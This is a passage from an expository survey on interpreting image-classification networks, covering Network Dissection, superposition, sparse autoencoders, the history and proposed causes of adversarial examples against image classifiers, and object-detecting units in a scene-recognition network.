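Looking only at the top images also ignores how the rest are ranked. In the table, the top two photographs for (0.8, −0.6) make it look like a dog direction, but the dog in a car scores only 0.8. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem, writing that such an analysis describes a particular set of images and doesn't explain what the layer does with all others.

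The top images also don't show that the network uses a direction. Suppose the next layer has a single unit, with weights 0.6 and 0.8. Moving the activations along (0.8, −0.6) changes its input by 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6, which is zero, so the network ignores this direction even if its top images are all dogs. The same objection applies to single units. The 2013 paper made a valid point here, because every unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the activations below and so usually responds to a mixture of units.

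### Scoring units against labelled concepts

Four years later, a team at MIT tested the claim with labels in place of the eye. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, merged several collections of images into one with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. People had outlined most of the objects and parts pixel by pixel. The method treats each unit as if its job were to paint one of these concepts:

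1. Run the network on every image and find the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds in only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge the unit's feature map to the size of the image and mark the area above the threshold.
3. Compare the marked area $M$ with the labelled area $L$ of each concept, added up over the images:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\sum|M\cap L|}{\sum|M\cup L|}$$

4. Count the unit as a detector of its best concept if this overlap score is above 0.04.

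If a unit marks 100 pixels, the lamps in the images cover 80, and 30 pixels belong to both, the score is 30/150, or 0.2. Unmarked lamp pixels and marked pixels outside the lamps both lower the score.

The threshold of 0.04 is low. If a unit marks 100 pixels and lamps cover 100, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough for the unit to count as a lamp detector. "Detector" therefore means much less here than it does for a system that draws boxes around objects. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not which networks had more of them.

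They also asked people to judge the labels. For units in AlexNet's fifth layer that people had been able to describe, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, raters accepted 37% and 82%, partly because the collection has few words for simple patterns.

### Rotating the layer

To compare units with random directions fairly, Bau and colleagues rotated a whole layer. In the two-unit example, this means replacing the units with the directions (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The rotation loses no information, because the two old numbers can be calculated from the new ones. If meaning belongs to the space rather than to individual units, the rotated layer should match about as many concepts as before, though perhaps different ones.

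They took an AlexNet trained to recognise places such as kitchens and coasts, and rotated its 256 fifth-layer maps at random. The number of different concepts that had a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced it less.

The network's answers need not change at all. If $f$ is the part of the network up to the rotated layer, $g$ the part above it and $Q$ the rotation, one can define a new upper part by

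$$g'(r)=g(Q^Tr)$$

where $r=Qf(x)$ and $Q^T$ undoes the rotation. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the work, then checked whether training could cope with a rotated layer too. They froze the convolutional layers of a similar network and retrained the layers above. Accuracy was 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it.

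The longer paper repeated the full rotation ten times on two networks, including an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The number of matched concepts dropped in both, though less in the ImageNet network, which had fewer to begin with. The paper also contains a direct warning about the 2013 method. In the rotated layer, the top patches for a "head" direction looked highly consistent, but across the whole collection the direction overlapped less with heads than the best single unit did.

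### How much of the 2013 claim survives

For the fifth layer, the rotation test refutes the claim that units are no better than random directions. Most rotated directions would match mixtures such as "half lamp, half sofa", which people would hardly call concepts, so concepts missing from the list of 1,197 are unlikely to explain the result.

Szegedy and colleagues wrote about high-level units, and the highest units in AlexNet are fully connected. Bau and colleagues could not score these units because their method compares feature maps with outlines, and fully connected units have no feature maps.

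Their results also support a weaker version of the 2013 conclusion. A fifth of the matched concepts remained after the rotation, and the retrained layers worked almost as well with the rotated numbers as with the original ones. The information is in the space as a whole, as Szegedy and colleagues said, but people can interpret it more easily by looking at single units.

A likely reason is the ReLU. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a layer's axes a privileged basis if something in the design makes them different from other directions. The ReLU does this because it acts on each unit separately. For example, suppose the activations before the ReLU are (3, −1), and a quarter turn changes $(a, b)$ into $(-b, a)$. Applying the ReLU first gives (3, 0), which the turn changes to (0, 3). Turning first gives (1, 3), which the ReLU doesn't change. Because the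 order matters, training can't swap one set of axes for another without changing what the network computes. Word lists of the kind in the 2013 comparison have no such step, so their axes are arbitrary.

Some evidence for special axes doesn't depend on a list of human concepts. If the axes were arbitrary, rotating one network would not make its units any less similar to another's. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compares convolutional networks that started training from different random weights and finds that they tend to arrive at similar, though not identical, axes in both early and late convolutional layers. According to *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), the axes of convolutional networks are close to the best possible alignment, much closer than those of the language models it studies. It also cautions that an axis can be special in this sense without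 standing for a single thing.

### Units that respond to several things

Some units clearly stand for more than one thing. The R-CNN team had shown a unit that responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots. Researchers now call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, and Elhage and colleagues proposed the superposition hypothesis to explain why training should produce such units. An image network can use far more features (properties such as "dog face" or "left-facing curve") than it has units in a layer. Because most features are absent from most images, the network can store several of them in the same few units, with occasional mix-ups.

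Suppose a layer has two units and three features to store: dog faces, dots and text. Three directions of length 1 at equal angles will do:

$$d_{\text{dog}}=(0.5,\,0.87),\qquad d_{\text{dots}}=(0.5,\,-0.87),\qquad d_{\text{text}}=(-1,\,0)$$

The layer adds up the directions of whatever is in the image. To read a feature back, one multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, adds up the products and applies a ReLU. With $W$ holding the three directions as its columns, this is the toy model

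$$h=Wf,\qquad f'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^Th+b)$$

where $f$ lists the features present, $f'$ is what one recovers, and the bias $b$ is zero here.

| In the image | Units 1 and 2 | Recovered: dog, dots, text |
|---|---|---|
| Dog face | 0.5, 0.87 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Dots | 0.5, −0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Text | −1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Dog face and dots | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Unit 1 is polysemantic because it responds with 0.5 to both a dog face and dots, although the layer as a whole distinguishes the two. Before the ReLU, a dog face alone also produces values of −0.5 for dots and text, and the ReLU sets both to zero, which removes the interference. When two features occur together, each is recovered at half strength. When all three occur together, they cancel out.

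Whether this is worthwhile depends on how rare the features are. If each is present in 5% of images, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only 0.7% of images. A network that gave dog faces and dots a unit each would have no unit left for text and would miss it in the 5% of images that contain it. If each feature were present in half of all images, the mix-ups would affect half of all images.

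Elhage and colleagues found this trade-off in small networks trained on artificial features. A network with two units and five features of unequal importance stored only the two most important features when all five were common, each in its own direction. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same model with equally important features and describes an intermediate stage in which some directions overlap while other features are still missing. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of units as a simple baseline measure of crowding. For the three directions above, this is 3/2, or 1.5 features per unit.

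The hypothesis accounts for both the 2013 and the 2017 results. The ReLU makes features more likely to line up with units, which would explain why rotation removes so many matches. But there are too few units for each feature to have its own, so some features don't line up with units, and some units are hard to interpret on their own.

An experiment by Zhou and colleagues fits this too. They removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled the fifth layer from 256 units to 768. The units then matched many more concepts, while the network's accuracy stayed about the same. However, more units have more chances to match something on the list, and a further increase to 1,024 or 2,048 units did not significantly raise the number of concepts matched. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks.

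### Looking for better directions

Random directions are a weak baseline for judging single units, because each one combines all the units in the layer. If the superposition hypothesis is right, a few well-chosen directions should do better than single units.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, looked for such directions in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on small photographs in ten categories. They sorted the images into clusters with similar activations and took one direction per cluster. They then used a program to score each direction by the visual similarity of its top five images. The program's scores had roughly agreed with human judgments for early layers. The cluster directions scored higher than the layer's 256 units.

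This test repeats the 2013 one with a program instead of a person judging the images, so it shares some of the weaknesses. A direction that points at a cluster of similar images will naturally have similar images at the top of its ranking. Even in untrained networks, the cluster directions scored higher than the units, so the gap need not come from anything the network learned. The results for pairs are more telling. When Klindt and colleagues added two units together, the sum usually scored lower than the better of the two, though a fair number of pairs scored higher. Superposition with partly aligned features would produce roughly this pattern.

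The most popular tool for finding directions is the sparse autoencoder. Le and colleagues had trained one on images, as a network in its own right. The newer kind trains on the activations of another network, whose weights stay fixed. It approximates each list of activations $x$ by

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ are learned directions, $b$ is a constant, and the strengths $f_i(x)$ come from a weighted sum of the activations followed by a ReLU. There are usually more directions than units. Training minimises

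$$\Big\|x-b-\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

so the program has to reproduce the activations with as little total strength as possible.

The penalty singles out the right directions. The activations (0.5, 0.87) could be 0.5 of unit 1's axis plus 0.87 of unit 2's, with a penalty of 1.37 (taking $\lambda=1$). They could also be one dog face, with a penalty of 1. Since the three directions above add up to zero, two dog faces plus one each of dots and text would fit as well, but with a penalty of 4. The single dog face has the lowest penalty of the three. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) bases a general argument on the mathematics of compressed sensing, which shows when a short list is enough to recover a long one whose entries are mostly zero.

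The penalty can also produce misleading features. If dog faces and dots often occur together, representing them as two features, each with an activation of 1, gives a penalty of 2. An autoencoder with a spare direction can reduce the penalty to 1 by learning "dog face with dots" as a single feature.

### Sparse autoencoders on Inception V1

Inception V1 was a natural network for testing sparse autoencoders, because researchers had already sorted many of its early units by hand. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers, with two to eight times as many features as units. She drew examples at random from ten levels of activation, from weak to strong, rather than relying only on the images that activated a feature most.

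Some features were clearer than any unit. One responded to a gradual change in brightness, and earlier researchers had failed to categorise the unit that contributed most to it. Another unit responded to boundaries, more strongly to those with fur on one side. The autoencoder appeared to split this unit into a general boundary feature and a fur boundary feature with the same orientation.

The best-controlled result concerns curve detectors, units that respond to curves at a particular orientation. The known curve detectors did not cover every orientation. Gorton tested features on drawn curves of many orientations and radii, and found some that matched the known units and others that responded to the missing orientations. Drawn curves are better evidence than photographs because the tester knows exactly what changes from one to the next.

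One unit responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and a leftover that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the leftover was a fault of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. The leftover weakened and the single-curve features grew. This supports her suspicion but also shows that the result depends on a setting the researcher picks. It is easier to stop at the setting that gives the expected result.

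Gorton called the work a very early report and did not try to show that her examples were typical. To save computing time, she trained her autoencoders on only one branch in each of two layers with parallel branches, expecting each feature to stay within a branch. Later experiments showed that many features spread across several branches, so her autoencoders would have missed parts of them. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continued this line of work but left explaining the whole network to future work.

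### Newer image networks and the problem of scoring

Most recent work concerns larger image networks that are not convolutional. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to image encoders, a model that handles images and text together, and an image generator. It concludes that the features are useful for interpreting and steering the models.

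Others doubt that researchers can tell a good feature from a bad one. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) scored features by having a language model guess what each one responds to, given written descriptions of patches from five strongly activating images and the feature's activations on them. A language model then used the guess to predict the feature's activation on patches from ten other images, five strongly activating and five random. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. The team checked the score in a user study and compared it with the usual measures, such as how many features are active at once and how alike a feature's top images are. The usual measures didn't agree with the new score or with one another. The new score is also limited, because a feature that responds to something the written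 descriptions leave out would score low.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, went back to human labels, as Network Dissection had done. They matched features to labelled properties of birds, such as a striped belly, then used an image-editing program to change one property while keeping the bird, its pose and the background the same. A matched feature should switch on when its property appears and off when it disappears. Suppose the program changes a plain belly to a striped one in 100 images. If the features for "striped" switch on in 60 images and off in 5, their average change is 0.55. If the features for "plain" switch off in 50 and on in 10, their average change is −0.40. The score is the first average minus the second, 0.95.

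The team also scored an autoencoder with random weights. This in effect repeats the 2013 experiment, because the autoencoder's features are random directions in a trained network's layer. On a popular measure based on how similar a feature's top images are to each other, it had nearly the same average score as the trained autoencoders. Pure noise did too, so the measure is at fault. On the edited images, both the random directions and the noise scored close to zero.

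Larger sets of features from one common type of autoencoder matched the bird labels better but responded worse to the edits. Klotz and colleagues recommend sets of moderate size. Even the best features recovered only part of what a classifier trained on the labels could find in the same activations.

The edits show whether a feature follows a property of the image, but not whether the network uses that feature for its answer. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier advice to change the learned features themselves as well as look at top images. In the two-unit example, raising the activations along (0.8, −0.6) would leave the next layer's output unchanged.

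## Adversarial examples, 2013

Szegedy and colleagues also found, for every image they tried, a change that a person could barely see but that made the network give a wrong answer. They called the altered images adversarial examples. It was hard to explain why a network that did so well on new photographs would fail on these, and researchers still disagree about the cause.

### Searching for the smallest change

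Let $x$ be an image with $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, $f(x)$ the label the network gives it, and $l$ a wrong label of the researchers' choosing. They looked for the change $r$ that solves

$$\min_r \|r\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps every pixel value in range, so the result is still an image. Activation maximisation looks for the strongest response anywhere, but this search stays as close as possible to a real image.

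For a weighted sum of pixels the answer is easy. With the weights $(2,-1,2)$, the smallest change that raises the sum by 0.9 is $(0.2,-0.1,0.2)$, which has a norm of 0.3 and points along the weights. A deep network has no such formula, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised

$$c\,|r|+\mathrm{loss}_f(x+r,\,l)$$

with the pixels still kept in range. The loss is small when the network is confident of the wrong label $l$, and $c$ sets the cost of changing the image. They used L-BFGS, a standard method that estimates the curvature of a function from recent gradients, and tried different values of $c$. (The paper asks for the smallest $c$ that works. This looks like a slip, since a larger $c$ gives a smaller change.) The method can miss the best solution, so even smaller changes may exist.

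On AlexNet, the published examples all became "ostrich", whatever the photograph showed. The team chose them strictly at random. The paper measures distortion as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (x'_i-x_i)^2}{n}}$$

where $x'$ is the altered image and $n$ the number of pixel values. The average over 64 examples was 0.0065, or about 1.7 of the 255 steps between black and white. The team had to multiply the differences by ten to show them in print.

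Random changes to an image do far less harm than adversarial ones. On handwritten digits, random noise with a strength of 1 made the images hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a strength of 0.063 reduced its accuracy to zero.

The team also tested Google's 2012 network, which had learned from unlabelled video frames. They kept its weights fixed and trained a classifier to recognise cars from its top-layer activations. Slight changes to photographs of cars made the classifier miss the cars, so the problem isn't limited to networks that learn their filters from labels.

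### Examples that fool a second network

If adversarial examples came from accidents of one training run, a network trained on other images should classify them correctly. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split MNIST's training digits into two halves of 30,000. They trained two networks with different layouts on one half and a third network on the other. They then altered the test digits until the first network got every one wrong, and gave them to the other two. These are the error rates:

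| Change to the test digits | Same half, different layout | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Made for the first network (strength 0.062) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise (strength 0.06) | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for the first network, amplified to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise (strength 0.1) | 2.8% | 2.7% |

An error of 5.9% is more than twice what noise causes, but the third network still got 94% of the digits right. That is unsurprising because the smallest change that fools the first network only barely fools it, and a slight difference between two networks can undo the effect. The amplified examples are better evidence, because they fooled the third network 43% of the time even though it shared no training images with the first.

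These networks were fully connected rather than convolutional, with two hidden layers and smooth activation functions. The paper gives no comparable figures for convolutional networks and mentions only early experiments on AlexNet that suggested similar behaviour.

### A bound that rules out nothing

How much can a small change grow on its way through AlexNet? For each layer $k$, with output $\phi_k$, Szegedy and colleagues computed a number $L_k$ such that

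$$\|\phi_k(x)-\phi_k(x+r)\|\le L_k\|r\|$$

for every input $x$ and every change $r$. A ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, and neither does pooling over separate neighbourhoods, so they took $L_k$ from the weights alone. It is the largest factor by which the weights can stretch any list of numbers. For the whole network one multiplies the factors:

$$2.75\times10\times7\times7.5\times11\times3.12\times4\times4\approx 790{,}000$$

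A small product would have guaranteed that small changes to an image could not change the network's top choice. If the correct class leads the next one by 10, the list of scores has to change by at least $10/\sqrt2$, or about 7, to reverse their order. No change to the image with a norm below 7/790,000, or about 0.00001, can do that. Making one pixel value one step brighter is a change of 1/255, which is over 400 times too large for the guarantee to apply.

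A large product of the layers' bounds doesn't show that adversarial examples exist, as Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer can at most double a change in its input, so each has a bound of 2 and the product is 4, but together the layers return the original numbers. Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising large bounds during training. One of them, Joan Bruna, had already built a similar limit into his scattering network.

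### What the earlier pictures had missed

AlexNet classified a photograph of a dog as an ostrich after changes too small to see, even though the dog's face looked the same. Anyone who had studied the network's units and concluded that it recognises dogs by their faces would have expected it to still recognise the dog. That description may still hold for ordinary photographs, but it can fail for images almost identical to them. Szegedy and colleagues remarked that inspecting units had so far done little more than confirm people's intuitions.

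Zeiler and Fergus had found that the network's answer stayed stable when they moved or enlarged a photograph slightly. Such changes occur in real photographs, and nobody had reason to try the much stranger ones that an optimiser finds. Saliency maps were computed from the gradient, which also gives the direction of the attack. But a map highlights the few pixels with the largest derivatives, while an attack can add up the effects of all of them, so a network can be extremely sensitive even when nothing stands out on the map.

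### Confident answers for meaningless images

Adversarial examples start from a real image. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started without one and produced images that look like nothing in particular but that a close copy of AlexNet labelled with high confidence. They used an evolutionary search, which makes random changes to images and keeps the best image so far for each class.

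In one version, each pixel changed separately. After 20,000 rounds the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 21.6%, though for 45 classes an image that looked like static reached at least 99%. In the other, a small formula computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. After 5,000 rounds the median was 88.1%, about the same as for natural photographs.

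Many of the patterned images make some sense once one knows the label. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Removing some copies of a repeated element usually lowered the confidence a little. Nguyen and colleagues took this to suggest that the network learns small and medium-sized patterns rather than the overall structure of objects. The later success of BagNets fits this interpretation.

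A softmax has no option for "none of these", so a high confidence figure means only that one class score is well above the rest. The researchers therefore added a class for fooling images and retrained the network. On ImageNet, this lowered the network's median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same kind of formula into the new class, so it had partly learned to detect the style. On handwritten digits, 15 rounds of retraining didn't help.

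Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a digit network can be fooled without a search. They gave one network 10,000 images of random noise, and it assigned some digit a probability above one half for 98% of them. They concluded that the patterns in the evolved images came from the search method and aren't especially good at fooling networks. This is convincing for digits, but on ImageNet the patterned images were much better at fooling networks than the static.

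### Many small changes that add up

Szegedy and colleagues had guessed that adversarial examples are like the rational numbers: extremely rare, but found close to every image. Goodfellow and colleagues disagreed. In their view the cause is that networks behave too much like weighted sums. If $w$ is a list of $n$ weights with an average size of $m$, and each pixel changes by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by

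$$w\cdot\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)=\epsilon\,m\,n$$

A 224×224 colour image has $n=150{,}528$ pixel values. If the weights have an average size of $m=0.01$ and every pixel value changes by one brightness step, $\epsilon=1/255$, in the direction that raises the weighted sum, the sum grows by about 5.9. If the scores were 3, 1 and 0, adding 5.9 to the second would raise its probability from 11% to 98%. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and if all the weights have about the same size, it typically changes the sum by $\epsilon m\sqrt n$, or about 0.015. On the six-by-six picture of the white post, even the best-aligned change would add only 0.0014.

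If a deep network is roughly linear near a photograph, one backward pass is enough for an attack:

$$\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

where $J$ is the loss for the correct label $y$ and $\eta$ the change to the image. This is the fast gradient sign method. On handwritten digits, with $\epsilon=0.25$, it raised one deep network's error to 89.4%. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits. A simple weighted sum that told 3s from 7s went from 1.6% error to 99%. This is strong evidence that depth isn't necessary for the problem.

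Linearity could also explain why an adversarial example made for one network can fool another. Different networks trained for the same task may all resemble the same linear classifier, and so be vulnerable to the same changes to an image. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested whether networks are close to linear between an image and its adversarial version. A ReLU network is exactly linear as long as no unit switches on or off, so they could divide the line between the two images into pieces on which the network is linear. They found many pieces, usually more than in a random direction. The slopes also varied, and the gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than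 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces, whereas the explanation that ordinary networks are "too linear" would suggest that they have more.

This refutes the claim that the network is linear around the image. It matters less for the attack's arithmetic, which needs only the slope along one line. Suppose the gradient is $(1,0)$ at the start and $(1,3)$ halfway, and the attack changes only the first pixel. The gradient has changed by 300%, but the slope in the direction of the attack is still 1. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) uses this weaker condition in a proof about fully connected networks with random weights. As the number of inputs grows, a relatively tiny step along the gradient almost certainly reverses the sign of the output. These networks are untrained, so their weakness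 can't come from anything they learned.

### Fragile patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the photographs. With labels $y$ of 1 and −1, they call a feature $h$ (any number computed from an image) useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst small change $\delta$:

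$$\mathbb E[\,y\,h(x)\,]>0,\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,h(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

Their claim is that photographs contain many features that are useful but not robust, and that ordinary training uses them because they improve accuracy.

For example, take an image with 10,000 pixels, each equal to $0.02\,y$ plus random noise of strength 1, where the label $y$ is +1 or −1. A single pixel is a very weak clue to the label. Averaging all the pixels reduces the noise to 0.01, so the sign of the average matches the label about 98% of the time. But if an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.04 against the label, which is far less than the noise in each pixel, the average is wrong about 98% of the time. The classifier here is a plain weighted sum, so this account is consistent with Goodfellow's arithmetic, and it adds a reason why training would give weight to so many weak clues.

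In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a wrong label, then recorded that label as the correct one. A person would see, for example, a dog wrongly labelled "cat". Surprisingly, a new network trained only on these images was fairly accurate on normal test images with their true labels, so the alterations to the dog images must have contained real information about cats. In a reverse experiment, they computed images that matched the originals only in the activations of an attack-resistant network. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with some resistance to attack.

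This matters for pictures made by activation maximisation, because a prior that removes the speckle may also hide patterns the network relies on. But these patterns may be less strange than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some are small details that seem meaningless alone but are entangled with robust features.

The account doesn't cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues themselves mention adversarial examples that Nakkiran constructed, from which a new network can't learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of a particular set of weights. The random networks of Montanari and Wu are another exception, since they have learned no features from data.

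### Interference between features

A newer explanation is based on superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. The features' directions then overlap, so raising one feature can slightly raise the reading of others. If a target feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, raising all of those by 0.05 raises the target's reading by 0.5, ten times as much as raising the target itself by 0.05. Such combinations are rare in normal images, but an attacker can create them deliberately.

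Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became easier to attack as they stored more features per unit, but hesitated to apply this to real networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the test with 100 features in 20 units and also found that training the toy networks to resist attacks made them store fewer features per unit. The link wasn't perfect, because networks that stored their features in opposite pairs were unusually hard to attack.

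The evidence from real image networks is indirect, because nobody can yet control how much superposition they contain. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of ResNet18, an eighteen-layer network, and found that the autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately for the versions that were more resistant to adversarial attack. They took this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other cause. Another possible cause is that resistant networks discard fine detail, which would leave less to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis also found that a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features in the last stage as normal images did, while the fast gradient sign method hardly changed the number.

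*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) predicted the best attack on small networks from the overlaps between classes. Attacks found by following the gradient matched the prediction closely, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92. But these networks were linear, and in any linear network the gradient points almost exactly along the best attack, with or without superposition. A more informative result is that the share of attacks that transferred from one network to another rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangement of features in the two networks became more alike.

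Stevinson and colleagues call superposition a sufficient but not a necessary cause of adversarial examples. The weighted sum that distinguished 3s from 7s supports the claim that it isn't necessary, since it has no middle layer to store anything in. The explanations are more compatible than their titles suggest, because in each of them many small effects add up in one direction, but they differ on why a trained network has such directions. Gorton and Lewis wrote in 2025 that there was no consensus on the basic mechanism.

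### How robust image classifiers are now

The main defence is adversarial training, which uses the worst version of each training image that an attack can find within a set limit:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\delta}\;L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The standard test is AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, and *VanillaBench* (2026) takes its 30 robust ImageNet networks from a public ranking that uses it. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give figures for four strong networks on 1,000 photographs, counting only the first guess. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 4/255.

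| Network | Correct, normal photographs | Correct, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

These networks do much better than AlexNet, but even the best of them misclassifies more than a third of the photographs under attack. A new attack could lower their accuracy further, since the test covers only known attacks.

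Reznik and colleagues also tested whether robust networks see as people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the four networks disagreed, for example over whether a picture showed a lion or a golden retriever, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network agreed with people about half the time. The average had to be 50%, because whenever one of the two networks agreed with a person, the other didn't. Another 17 robust networks agreed with people 67% of the time, which is a fairer figure because those networks weren't used to make the pictures. People agreed with one another 81% of the time.

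## Object detectors in a scene-recognition network, 2014

Researchers went on studying single units even though adversarial examples had given people a reason to distrust simple descriptions of them. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) examined a network with AlexNet's design that was trained to name places, such as bedrooms and art galleries. They reported that many of its units detected particular objects, although no objects were labeled in training. Six years later, a team led from the University of Bristol argued that such units should not be called "object detectors". Both groups use the term for a single unit, not for a system that draws boxes around objects.

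The MIT team compared two networks with the same arrangement of layers. One was trained to recognize 1,000 kinds of object from 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, and the other to recognize 205 kinds of place from 2.4 million photographs in a collection called Places. The top-ranked label was correct 57.4% of the time for the object network and 50.0% for the place network.

Places are a good subject for studying recognition networks because it is easier to say what the intermediate steps might be. A bedroom consists of things like a bed and a lamp, which have names and can stand almost anywhere in the room. Faces are harder because people would list their parts as eyes, nose and mouth, but a network might do just as well with parts that have no name.

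### Stripping a photograph down

The team first looked for the parts of a photograph that the network needed. A program divided the photograph into segments and repeatedly removed the one whose loss lowered the correct class score least, until the network's answer became wrong. It removed each segment by editing brightness changes rather than pasting in a grey patch, which should leave fewer false edges.

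The team then repeated the process with photographs from the SUN database, in which people had outlined the objects. The bed remained at the end in 87% of bedrooms, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. Bookcases remained in 96% of bookstores and paintings in 81% of art galleries.

Size alone probably doesn't explain why removing a bed does more damage, because walls also cover much of the picture and were mostly removed. The result is good evidence that the network relies on beds to recognise bedrooms, but not that any single unit responds to beds, since the information could be spread over the whole layer.

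### Measuring what a unit can see

The second procedure measures a unit's receptive field. The layout of the network gives only an upper limit on the field's size, because some pixels within that limit have hardly any effect on the unit. The team took the images that activated a unit most and covered a patch of 11×11 pixels with random values, moving it three pixels at a time to make about 5,000 versions of each image. This is the grey-square test with a smaller patch, applied to one unit's activation. For each image, they mapped how much the unit's activation changed as the patch moved. They then centred the maps on the place where the unit had responded most and averaged them.

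| Layer | Largest possible width (pixels) | Measured, places network | Measured, ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool1 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| Pool2 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| Convolutional 3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| Convolutional 4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| Pool5 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

A pool5 unit therefore responds mostly to about 14% of the area that could affect it, so its position in its map is much more informative than one would expect from the theoretical width of 195. The measured widths may be somewhat too small, though, because here too, covering something that matters doesn't always change the activation.

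### Asking people what a unit's images share

In the third procedure, the team showed paid online workers the 60 images that activated a unit most, with only the active region visible. A worker named what the regions had in common, marked the images that didn't fit, and put the name into one of six groups, from simple elements and colours up to objects and whole scenes. To check that workers were paying attention, the team included three images that hardly activated the unit. The unit's precision is the share of images that fitted. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a precision above 75%, and the team sorted only these into groups.

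In both networks, the early layers had more units for simple elements and colours, and the later layers had more for objects and scenes. The places network had a larger share of object units than the ImageNet network, which had more units for parts of objects, especially around the fourth layer. By the team's count, which treats each feature map as one unit, 141 of the 256 units (55%) in pool5 of the places network detected objects. It isn't clear whether all 141 met the 75% mark.

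Workers could choose any name and then decided for themselves which images fitted it, so a broad name would raise the precision. The team also didn't test random combinations of units in the same way. MIT researchers made that comparison three years later, in Network Dissection, and found that single units matched far more concepts than random combinations did.

Fifteen units in the places network responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. Each of the six lamp units responded most strongly to a particular type of lamp. In the ImageNet network, fifteen units responded to dogs. To find out why units responded to certain objects, the team counted how often each object appears in SUN and for how many kinds of place it is the most informative object. The number of units per object had a correlation of 0.54 with the object's frequency and 0.84 with the number of kinds of place. The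 network seems to learn the objects that help it tell places apart, rather than the most common ones.

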